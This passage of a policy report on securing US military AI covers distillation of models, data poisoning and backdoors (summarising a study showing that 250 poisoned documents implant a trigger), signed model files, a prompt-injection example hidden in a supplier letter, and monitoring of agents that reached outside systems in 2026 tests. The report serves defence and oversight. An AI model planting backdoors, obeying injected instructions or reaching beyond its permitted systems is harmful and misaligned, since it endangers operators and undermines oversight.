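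Leading developers publish little about the security level they have reached, and the speaker in the 2025 talk had to estimate it because no company had stated it. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 the same month, it described two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but its policy did not cover state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels and recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This recommendation does not show that the company has reached SL4, and the DoD would need to run its own tests to find out.

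### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to copy much of what the model does. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The copy has different weights and is often weaker than the original, but making it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. But distillation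 is a standard technique and the incentive to use it is obvious, so the reports are broadly believable.

Anthropic's figures show why the measures against weight theft don't help when a thief collects a model's answers instead. At 1,000 words each, all 16 million answers would come to about 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of the terabyte model. The thief also doesn't have to evade security controls to get this data out, because the company sells the answers. Each account had fewer than 700 exchanges on average, which a busy customer could easily match.

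To detect distillation, a company has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of new customers asking similar questions. RAND includes this monitoring in SL3, along with limits on how fast each customer can use the model. At SL4, the company also alters outputs slightly to make them less useful to an imitator. RAND considers rate limits and altered outputs less reliable than most of its other measures. A company can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is good training material, but it has to show the answers to keep its customers.

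For the DoD, the danger depends on who can use the model. Only cleared staff can query model B, so a foreign intelligence service would need an insider or a captured terminal. Any paying customer may be able to query the commercial version of model A. Keeping the military copy in an SL5 facility would not prevent that, but it would protect whatever the model had learned from classified data.

Training methods can leak in a similar way. An engineer can explain a useful idea in a short conversation, and no cap on data will prevent that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. The same researchers recommend dividing knowledge so that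 few employees know the whole method, and expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does.

### Whether "similar" protection would stop a leading state

Section 1513 requires the top tier to provide protection "similar" to that of national security systems. Those systems vary widely, so the fairest comparison is with the strictest of them, the networks for top-secret intelligence. The SL4 and SL5 entries come from RAND.

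| | Top-secret network | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Separate from the internet | A few controlled connections | Isolated, or sealed hardware that can't release the weights |
| Outgoing data | Controlled transfers, usually with no cap on volume | About 5% of the weights a year | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network |
| Data in use | No general duty to encrypt | Confidential computing when available | Isolated network or sealed hardware |
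| Building | Built to intelligence standards | Guarded, separate room | Equivalent to intelligence standards, with armed guards |
| Independent layers of defence | No fixed number | Four | Eight |

RAND treats protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence as one of many SL5 requirements. Thiergart and colleagues likewise plan to build the full SL5 standard by adding to the DoD's Impact Level 6 and the CNSS rules for national security systems. So a contractor could meet the government's rules for national security systems and still fall short of SL5, mainly because those rules aren't written for a secret that is a single file of known size and has to run all day.

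Government networks have some advantages over a private SL5 site. Their operators can use encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified data, which are normally available only to the government and its contractors. Intelligence agencies can also warn these operators about specific attackers. If "similar" protection included these devices and warnings, it would help a developer more than another list of controls would.

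RAND names US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. In 2016 a CIA engineer copied the agency's hacking tools from an internal network, and WikiLeaks began to publish them the next year. An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Users had shared administrator passwords, the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and the agency learned of the loss only from WikiLeaks.

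That network served an intelligence purpose, so it would legally count as a national security system. Yet one insider, whom RAND would put in OC3, took at least as much data as the useful part of a terabyte-sized model. The case shows that the legal category guarantees little protection unless the DoD also specifies the security measures. It doesn't prove that a well-run network would fail, because the case is a decade old and the CIA had neglected ordinary precautions.

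Even good protection has to survive repeated attempts. If each OC4 operation had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeded would be 40 per cent. RAND proposes more layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. An attacker with a one-in-three chance of defeating each independent layer would get through four layers about once in 81 attempts, and through eight about once in 6,561. In practice, the attacker's odds are better than this because one recruited administrator or one faulty chip may defeat several layers together.

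Protection at the standard of a well-run top-secret network, with a cap on outgoing data, would therefore probably stop most standard operations by a leading service, but would be unlikely to stop a top-priority operation reliably. RAND claims little more for SL5, which it defines as a system that could "plausibly" be said to stop most top-priority operations.

The DoD could make "similar" more precise by specifying in the framework which attackers a system must withstand, for instance OC4 for every system in the top tier and OC5 for the few that a rival would spend a billion dollars to get. It would also have to say whether that level applies to the developer's own copy of the weights, since a foreign service could steal that copy instead.

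## Protecting data, models and running systems from tampering

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights, but it doesn't stop an attacker from putting something into the model. An enemy doesn't need a copy of the weights to sabotage model B, the hypothetical targeting model.

An attacker has different openings at each stage of a model's life, and the owner has to look for different traces.

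| Stage | What an attacker could change | What would reveal it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Documents, images or their labels | An item with no traceable source, or one that differs from the original | Records of origin |
| Training | Code, settings or weights | Edits that nobody approved | Two-person approval and logs |
| Delivery | The finished files | A signature that doesn't match | Signed files |
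| Updates | The new version or its tuning data | Different results on the same tests | Retesting, and a saved earlier version |
| Operation | Inputs, linked data and permissions | Unusual queries, answers or actions | Monitoring, and a fallback |

### Poisoned training data

Developers take much of a language model's training text from the public web, where almost anyone can post. Attackers who plant text there often want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In model B, the trigger might be a pattern on a truck's roof that makes the model overlook the truck.

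*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That requirement would make large models very hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

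The researchers trained 72 models, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text. They compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger at the end. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, or about one word fragment in 620,000.

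The team found the same pattern when they tuned finished models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This experiment is closer to how the DoD adapts a commercial model. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers know less about how practical that would be.

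The figure of 250 may not carry over to military systems. The researchers tested a crude effect, gibberish, because they could measure it without further tuning. They didn't test whether a subtler fault, such as overlooking one kind of vehicle, needs more documents. They also put the documents directly into the training data. A web page would first have to pass the developer's filters, which could easily discard a page of random word fragments.

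They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the safety training and other tuning done before a commercial model is released. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Earlier studies of whether backdoors persist are inconclusive. It is also unclear whether the results hold at larger scales. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion word fragments, 250 such documents would supply about one fragment in 36 million, a far smaller share than in any of the experiments. Model B learns from images that the military or its contractors collect, so an attacker would need access to that collection.

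Even so, the results suggest that a tiny share of bad data can do harm, despite common reassurances. If a supplier promises that its data is 99.99 per cent clean, a set of 10 million items could still contain 1,000 poisoned ones.

Inspection can help with small datasets. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of 100,000 tuning images. An analyst who checks 1,000 of them at random has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. To have the same chance with 250 poisoned documents in a web-scale dataset of 10 billion, the analyst would also have to check 1 per cent, but that is 100 million documents, far too many to read. The analyst also has to recognise the poison, which is difficult if it is only a wrong label on a blurred image of a truck.

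Records of where training data came from are useful even when inspectors miss poisoned data. The record for each item should list its source, who labelled it, and which models were trained on it. If the FBI later arrests someone at a labelling company, the DoD can find every image that person handled and every model that needs retraining. The DoD can use these records to trace bad data to its source, but not to verify that a source was honest.

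### Changes during training

The main US military advice on these threats is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, July 2025). It divides model poisoning into three methods: adding false data, altering existing data or labels, and corrupting the learning process or the model itself. The third leaves no trace in the data, so inspecting the data would not reveal it. For example, an engineer could change the training code to skip every image with a certain marking.

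The guide's controls include separation of duties, two-person approval of changes, and logs of who used special privileges. The DoD also advises teams to watch the training run to make sure that the model learns from the right data and that nobody alters the system. If the team saves copies of the weights at intervals, investigators can later work out roughly when a strange behaviour first appeared.

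A second team can check ordinary software for tampering by rebuilding it from the same source code and comparing the two files. This rarely works for a large model. Thousands of chips add up numbers in slightly different orders, so two training runs usually produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either, and a second frontier run is too expensive to do only as a check.

For a military model as small as the submarine detector, which has 100 million weights, two separate teams can each train a version on separately collected recordings. Analysts can then investigate the few sounds on which the two versions disagree. An attacker would have to plant the same fault in both versions to avoid this check.

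### Signed files and what they prove

The developer can protect the finished model file in transit with a digital signature. A program first reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if even one of a trillion weights changes. The developer signs the hash with a secret key. The DoD confirms the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hash from the file it received. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it.

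A signature doesn't show that the file was safe when it was signed. A developer that trained on poisoned data will unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and an attacker who steals the signing key can sign anything. The key therefore needs at least as much protection as the model, and should preferably be kept in a device that never releases it.

Model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. Developers save a model by packing its weights into a file ("serialising" it). Some common formats let the file contain code that runs as soon as someone opens it, so an attacker could take over the computer before anyone uses the model. Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, and a contract could require one.

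The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, tightened the DoD's general rules on software delivery. All software on DoD networks must come with machine-readable evidence of its components, build process and security. Where the instruction's build rules apply, an automated process must record each step and produce a cryptographic chain of custody. Officials considering an outside supplier's product must ask whether its releases are signed and whether others can reproduce the build.

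These rules work better for the code around a model than for its weights. A list of software components can help identify a flawed library, but it doesn't show what a model learned from 10 billion documents. The equivalent for weights would be a signed record of each version's data sources, training code and test results.

### Testing updates and going back

Commercial models change often, and each update is another opportunity for tampering. The Department of Defense (DoD) advises teams to retest a model even when only its underlying software has changed, because a security fix can alter how the model performs. The DoD authorises the computer system that runs a model rather than the model itself, so adding a new model to an approved system usually needs no new authorisation. A cybersecurity team must still assess the model, and the responsible official can require a new authorisation. This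 approach saves time, but it makes the team's assessment the main barrier against a tampered model.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. If model B makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen images, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 images of that kind. But if none of the 3,000 images contains the attacker's roof pattern, the test gives no information about the backdoor, and adding more images of the same kind hardly helps.

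Testers can find more faults by searching for them deliberately. They can alter test images with patches, paint and odd markings, or show the old and new versions of a model the same images and study every disagreement. The second method needs few resources and works well for faults introduced by the update, but it misses faults that both versions share. Souly and colleagues list methods for detecting backdoors and drawing them out as a subject for further research, so the DoD can't yet buy a test that rules backdoors out.

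If an update proves faulty, the DoD needs to be able to return to an earlier version. The guide recommends containers, which package a program with what it needs to run, as one way to make this easier. It also lists keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software, two controls that seem to conflict. Operators need the old version in an emergency, but an attacker may also want them to return to it because it has a flaw that the update fixed. The DoD can satisfy both controls by storing signed old versions offline and deleting them from the machines in use.

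Rolling back a model works only if the earlier version is clean. Suppose an attacker poisons a model's training data in March and the DoD notices a fault in September. Restoring the August version would not help, because it was also trained on the poisoned data. Provenance records should show that the February version was the last one trained without the March data, and analysts would then have to decide whether it was still good enough for current operations.

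### Monitoring a system in use

An attacker can mislead a running model without changing its weights, for example by hiding instructions in a document (prompt injection). A supply officer might ask a model to summarise a letter from a supplier, unaware that the letter contains instructions to recommend that supplier, written in white text on a white page. The weights would still match their signature and the model would still pass its tests, so neither check would reveal the attack.

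To find such attacks, the operator has to compare the system's current behaviour with its normal behaviour. The Department of Defense warns that attackers may flood a system with junk data to influence its outputs, or send queries meant to make monitoring expensive. Officials may decide not to monitor a system if they record and justify the risk. That may be acceptable for a low-risk model, but it would be hard to defend for any system in the top tier under section 1513.

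Accuracy can fall without an attack. Model B, for example, might miss more vehicles because the enemy has bought new ones. Checking the signature helps to narrow down the cause. If the weights haven't changed, the problem lies in the inputs, the connected software, or something the model learned before delivery. This check doesn't work if the model keeps learning in service, because its weights then change for legitimate reasons and no longer match the signed version. An enemy can also try to influence that learning through the data the model collects on the battlefield. The DoD lets each organisation decide when learning should stop. For the top tier, fixed weights with scheduled updates would be the safer rule.

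During tests at AI companies in 2026, agents reached external computer systems, so monitoring must also cover the AI system's own actions. For a military agent, this means logging every command, file and connection, and limiting what the agent can do without a person's approval. The guide already calls for an agreement that sets out the purpose and authority of each link between an AI system and other systems, partly so that network defenders do not mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's. However, defenders who expect strange traffic from an agent may ignore an intruder who uses the agent's account.

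Monitoring is of little use without a fallback. Operators of model B need to be able to switch it off and give its work to analysts or older software, and they need to practice doing so. Otherwise, a commander who suspects tampering during a battle may keep using the model because there is no alternative.

### The policy and report that section 1512 requires

Section 1512 of the 2026 defence act requires the DoD to combine such measures in one department-wide policy. The policy must cover a list of threats, reproduced in AGORA, that includes malicious code in saved model files, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, jailbreaks, copying a model through its answers, and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require training for staff. The Congressional Research Service also lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts as risks, but section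 1512 doesn't name them. The DoD could treat both as supply-chain attacks, and leaving poisoning out would be odd because section 1513 names it for contractors.

The policy was due on 16 June 2026, and a report to the two armed services committees was due on 31 August. The DoD had to use the report to assess its current AI security practices, identify gaps and recommend improvements. The report also had to cover commercial products that protect AI while it runs, and AI that staff use without permission, including models from hostile countries.

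Neither the policy nor the report seems to be public. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come. Congress didn't require the DoD to publish either document, so it may have finished both since then without releasing them. The list of gaps would help contractors prepare for the framework under section 1513, and a public summary could leave out the details that would help an attacker.

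A separate programme for testing AI models will take longer. Under section 1533, the DoD has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, according to Basumallik and colleagues. By then, the DoD will probably have replaced many of the models it was using when Congress passed the act.

### From voluntary guidance to binding rules

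In the meantime, Department of Defense (DoD) teams have the Tailoring Guide. It covers both the DoD's own AI systems and those that contractors run on its behalf, but it is mostly advice, and each organisation can choose the controls it considers appropriate and feasible. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although teams should use it in their annual security reviews. The DoD also concedes that no single set of criteria can determine when a model is secure enough.

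This flexibility is reasonable for a department with thousands of different systems, but it becomes a weakness when a programme office is running late and can decide that an expensive control isn't feasible. The guide is also based on the old Risk Management Framework, and the Department of War (2025) announced a replacement for that framework ten weeks later. The guide's advice on particular threats is still sound, but officials will need a version that fits the replacement's five phases.

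Under the September 2026 instruction, DoD organisations may use AI tools to develop the department's proprietary software only if the tools' makers followed the guide's security requirements and the DoD has formally approved the tools. Contracts must guarantee that nobody uses government data or prompts to train outside models, and the DoD must be able to audit how staff use the tools.

The Department of War also tells programmers to treat code from an AI tool as unverified and put it through the same or similar security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Software teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test their software. If someone discovers a backdoor in a coding assistant, the department can use these records to find which programs contain the assistant's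 work.

That record could partly make up for section 1513's exclusion of contractors' own coding assistants. But the instruction is addressed to DoD organisations, which would have to pass the duty on to contractors in their contracts. It also exempts software funded by the DoD's research and prototype budgets until the software enters acquisition or operational use. Several of the DoD's agreements with AI companies began as prototypes, so a coding assistant could shape a system for years before anyone has to keep the record.

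Human review also has limits, because an assistant can write code faster than people can read it and a subtle flaw may look like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers would do best to concentrate on the functions an attacker would most want to control, such as those that check passwords, release weapons or install updates.

NIST is working on a more detailed set of controls, called overlays. They would select and adapt controls from Special Publication 800-53, the general US catalogue of security controls, for five uses of AI: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The DoD already draws its controls from that catalogue, so it could adopt the overlays without learning a new system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes plans to link the controls for developers to its guidance on secure AI development and on preventing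 misuse of powerful models.

Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025, followed in January 2026 by an outline of the predictive-AI overlay, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which it called a discussion draft. In late 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no complete draft of any overlay. The main update on the page since January was the project's new name, which NIST adopted in October to comply with the president's order on terminology.

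The predictive overlay would suit model B, which classifies images. Model A, the frontier model, would need the overlays for assistants and developers, and probably one of the overlays for agents. NIST has not published even an outline of any of these. The DoD could write its own integrity requirements for the section 1513 framework now, starting with signed weights, records of training data and retesting after updates. It could then replace them with NIST's controls when those are ready.

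## Cybersecurity rules for contractors and how compliance is checked

No standard DoD contract clause requires contractors to use signed weights or limit outgoing data, both of which protect their copies of a model. The current clauses predate the military's use of language models and protect government information, which usually doesn't include the weights of a commercial model.

### The duties in force

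The most basic requirements come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for US government purchases. Its clause 52.204-21 lists 15 of them, such as verifying users' identities, escorting visitors and keeping protection against malicious software up to date. A recent overhaul of the FAR renumbered the clause as 52.240-93 but kept the 15 requirements, according to MSLaw. The clause protects federal contract information, which the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) defines as information not meant for public release that the government provides, or a contractor generates for it, under a contract for a product or service. An unpublished delivery schedule would usually qualify.

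The DoD adds a stricter clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, for covered defense information (broadly, contractors' CUI). Besides reporting incidents within 72 hours, contractors must provide "adequate security" on each of their unclassified systems that handles this information. The DoD defines this as protection in proportion to the chance and consequences of loss, misuse or alteration, and the clause makes NIST SP 800-171 the minimum.

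Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, ranging from a second proof of identity at login to locks on server rooms. A contractor must also write a system security plan describing how each of its systems meets the requirements, and a schedule for fixing any shortfalls. NIST has since published Revision 3, and the DFARS clause refers to the "most current" version. But Summit 7's *The End of SPRS Scores Sort Of* explains that the DoD kept its contractors on Revision 2 through a class deviation, a standing order to depart from the published rules. A proposed government-wide rule on CUI is moving towards Revision 3, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, so a company with both military and civilian customers may eventually have to satisfy both versions.

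A contractor that puts covered defense information on another company's cloud must ensure that the cloud meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. The contractor must also ensure that the provider preserves evidence and gives investigators access after an incident (Federal Register, 2016). Under a later DoD memo, "equivalent" means that the provider has either a FedRAMP authorisation at Moderate or High, or an outside assessment confirming that it meets the whole Moderate baseline (Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy*, 2024).

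This rule already affects how contractors use AI. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into a public chatbot sends covered defense information to an outside cloud, and the engineer's employer has probably breached its contract unless the provider qualifies. Cloud systems that a company runs on the DoD's behalf fall under a separate DoD cloud security guide, according to Summit 7's *DFARS 7012*. The Impact Levels for the models on GenAI.mil come from that guide.

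Contractors must pass the DFARS clause on to a subcontractor only if the subcontractor needs covered defense information for its work. Suppose an integrator licenses a commercial model and builds a targeting application around it inside a DoD network. If the model's developer never receives the DoD's data, the integrator doesn't have to pass the clause on to the developer, even though the developer holds the original weights.

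### CMMC's three levels

For years the DoD mostly took contractors' word that they met these requirements. It introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance, and reduced the programme from five levels to three in 2021. Levels 1 and 2 keep the security requirements of the existing clauses unchanged and add an assessment, a result reported to the DoD and a named official who vouches for that result.

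| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who assesses under the programme's rules | What the DoD allowed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | Self-assessment |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | An accredited private assessor every three years; a few companies assess themselves | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Highly sensitive CUI in critical programmes | The 110, plus some from NIST SP 800-172 | A DoD assessment centre, every three years | Nothing; programme offices can't ask for it |

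At every cybersecurity level, a company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. A company with some gaps at Level 2 or 3 can receive a conditional status for up to 180 days. Where a contract specifies a level, the DoD's contracting officer must check the company's status in a DoD database before awarding the contract, exercising an option or extending the work.

### Why a company's own weights usually fall outside

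A CMMC status applies to an information system, not to a company. Suppose the developer of frontier model A keeps all its CUI, mostly DoD proposals and technical support requests, on 50 laptops and one server. It could earn a perfect Level 2 score for that small system while the cluster holding model A's weights remained out of scope. Separating CUI like this is lawful and sensibly limits costs. But a DoD official who sees "Level 2" beside the developer's name could easily assume that someone has checked the security of the weights.

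The developer didn't create the weights for the government, so they aren't CUI. A lawyer for the DoD could argue that the stricter DFARS clause still covers them, but the argument would probably fail for ordinary commercial weights. In its favor, covered defense information includes information that a contractor "used" to perform the contract, and the developer uses its weights to answer the DoD's prompts. The definition of technical information in *Subpart 204.73* also includes data sets and executable code, so software isn't excluded. However, technical information counts only if it has a military or space application and is already subject to controls on its use or release. A frontier model has military applications, but its usefulness to the military doesn't create such controls.

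The table shows how the definitions are likely to apply to what a developer holds.

| Asset | Likely status | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial base weights | Neither federal contract information nor CUI | None under these clauses |
| Weights tuned under a DoD contract | Federal contract information, and CUI if the DoD restricts their release | 15 requirements, or 110 |
| Controlled images that the DoD supplied for tuning | CUI | 110 requirements |
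| Prompts and logs with controlled military data | CUI | 110 requirements |

The second row is open to dispute, and the DoD could settle it by stating in the contract that the tuned weights are controlled technical information. It can't do the same for the base weights without stretching the definition.

The DFARS clause and CMMC also don't apply to contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items (broadly, goods that a company sells to the government unchanged). A model file that the DoD buys in its standard form might qualify, but a tuned model would not. Network access to a model looks more like a service than an item.

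Even if the rules covered the base weights, NIST SP 800-171 would give them limited protection. NIST wrote it to keep documents and data confidential on ordinary business systems. None of its 110 requirements limits the volume of outgoing data or calls for checking training data for poisoning. The Level 3 requirements come from a standard for defending against advanced attackers, so they would be a better starting point for the most capable models, but the DoD has suspended Level 3.

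### The suspension of outside assessments

The DoD planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow on 10 November 2026, Level 3 assessments in 2027, and full use across DoD contracts in 2028, as MeriTalk reports. In March 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* that outside factors could impede the programme.

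On 13 July 2026, the DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended the second phase four months before it was due to start. She blamed compliance costs and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. Under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, programme offices may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or 2. They must remove demands for private or government CMMC assessments from open solicitations, and contracting officers must remove them from existing contracts before the next option or at the next routine modification. The underlying security duties remain, and the DoD still conducts some assessments itself. Programme offices may also require further protections where law and regulation support them, so an office buying a frontier model could still demand more than the 110 requirements.

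A memo of 3 September turned the suspension into a binding rule and ordered contracting officers to remove all third-party assessment requirements, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The outlet expects this to be harder to reverse than a suspension. That may be true formally, but the DoD could restore outside assessments by revising the same class deviation again. The memo was the third revision since late June, and the July revision had already told contracting officers to remove or revise CMMC requirements.

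The September text also makes the CMMC clause automatic from 10 November 2028 for contracts that involve federal contract information or CUI on the contractor's systems. Until then, it applies only where a programme office asks for a CMMC level. The original schedule also ended in 2028, and the July revision has the same date, although *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, by the compliance software company Kiteworks, presents this as a two-year postponement. The change is that outside assessments didn't begin in 2026, and nobody has announced when they will.

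Davies gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Its members came from the Small Business Administration, the White House and DoD offices including acquisition, intelligence and legal. She committed to publishing the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the DoD received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half favoured a pause and some reform. Companies that want to avoid an assessment have a reason to support a pause, so the tally is a poor guide to whether assessments work. Assessors, who have the opposite interest, asked how the DoD would prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies conceded that this was "still something that we need to resolve".

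Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. At a House hearing on 18 November, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, testified that the task force considered clearer marking of CUI the best way to reduce the number of companies that bear the costs. According to MeriTalk, witnesses complained that companies have to secure whole packages of data because of vague markings, when only a small part needs protection. Third-party assessments were still suspended at the time of the hearing, eight days after the second phase should have begun.

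### How reliable self-assessments are

A company that assesses itself at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is -203. The company has an incentive to score itself generously because a poor score can lose it a contract, and it may lack staff who understand the requirements well enough to judge whether it meets them.

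The DoD can check a company's self-assessment with a Medium or High assessment. In a High assessment, government staff examine how the company has implemented the requirements. According to Kiteworks, a Defense Contract Management Agency assessment takes precedence over the company's own, and the company has 14 business days to contest the findings before the score goes into the database.

The largest known gap between a contractor's self-reported score and the government's assessment is that of Logzone, an Alabama company. According to National Law Review's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, Logzone reported a perfect 110, but the Defense Contract Management Agency scored it at -170, a difference of 280 out of a possible 313 points. Logzone paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy while knowing that it didn't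 comply with the cybersecurity requirements.

Mondaq's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under The False Claims Act In 2025* summarises a similar case, which MORSE, a Massachusetts contractor, paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025. The Justice Department said that MORSE had reported a score of 104 and that a consultant the company later hired scored it at -142. This check was private, which suggests that outside assessors can find serious problems too.

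Gaps of 280 and 246 points are too large to come from differences of interpretation. But investigators pursue the cases that look worst, so we can't infer from two settlements how often self-assessments are wrong. Most companies may report honestly, or many may overstate their scores by 20 points without anyone noticing.

Davies and her critics are arguing without knowing what share of contractors substantially overstate their scores. The DoD could find out by running High assessments on a random sample of contractors and publishing the results without names. If 30 companies in a sample of 100 had substantially overstated their scores, the true share would probably be between 22 and 40 per cent. That would be precise enough to decide whether self-assessment is acceptable for routine CUI.

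In February 2026 the DoD dropped a separate duty for contractors to carry out a basic self-assessment, but it kept the 110 requirements and its right to check them. A contractor with CUI could therefore be bound by every requirement without having to report a score to the DoD for how many it meets, unless a programme office asks for a CMMC level.

Market pressure replaces some of the lost checking. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, about 78 per cent of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor, while 22 per cent had delayed or slowed down. Only 23 per cent of prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the DoD, were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 40 per cent were still deciding (MeriTalk). Redspin profits from demand for certification, and companies that had abandoned it may have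 been less likely to answer. The results are still plausible, since many firms had already spent money on certification, but they are weak evidence about AI developers, few of which are small subcontractors that a prime contractor can pressure.

### Liability for false statements

When nobody checks a contractor in advance, the main deterrent is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

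In the largest cybersecurity settlement under the act so far, the defence and aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over contracts and subcontracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The companies did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

The Justice Department alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies billed the government while knowing they did not meet its cybersecurity requirements. For much of that time they allegedly had no proper system security plans and no adequate plans for fixing known gaps. From February 2023 they allegedly stored engineering documents, including covered defense information, with a cloud provider without ensuring it met the FedRAMP standard. They also allegedly failed to implement required controls and to submit valid assessments to the DoD's database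 (Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026)).

Consultants had told the companies in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that dozens of controls were missing. The government calculated that the companies would have scored -59 and 21 on those dates if they had written the security plans that a score requires. By that calculation, they improved by 80 points in six years but were still 89 points short of the full score of 110. The consultants' reports also supported the legal allegation that the companies knew controls were missing.

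The former head of cybersecurity at ILC brought the case and will receive $2.35 million, or 18 per cent of the settlement. He alleged that he had raised the problems internally and that the companies did nothing. Half of the $13 million counts as restitution, so the government settled for about twice its claimed loss instead of three times (Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026)). The government did not allege that anyone had stolen anything. A contractor can be liable if it bills under a contract while knowingly ignoring the security terms, even if no breach results.

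By Arnold & Porter's count, this was the 17th settlement since the Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and insiders started 11 of them. Ten days later, Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over similar allegations after two whistleblowers sued (Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics*, 2026). In the 2025 fiscal year, the government recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements (Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*). Seventeen settlements in five years is few for a supply base of many thousands of companies, so a contractor that neglects the rules may still expect to go unpunished.

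The act has two larger limits for AI. First, enforcement can come too late. The alleged failures at ILC began almost nine years before the settlement, and in that time a thief could have copied a model, used it and replaced it with a better one. Second, liability requires a false claim about a duty that exists. If no clause covers a developer's commercial weights, the developer can protect them badly without making a false claim when it bills the DoD.

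If a new AI clause were added under section 1513, a researcher who knew that their AI company kept forbidden copies of the weights on laptops could sue on the government's behalf. This would work best if the requirements were specific, such as two-person approval for every new copy. If the clause only required protection "similar" to that of national security systems, the company could plausibly say it had interpreted the word differently, and the government would struggle to prove that the company knowingly made a false statement.

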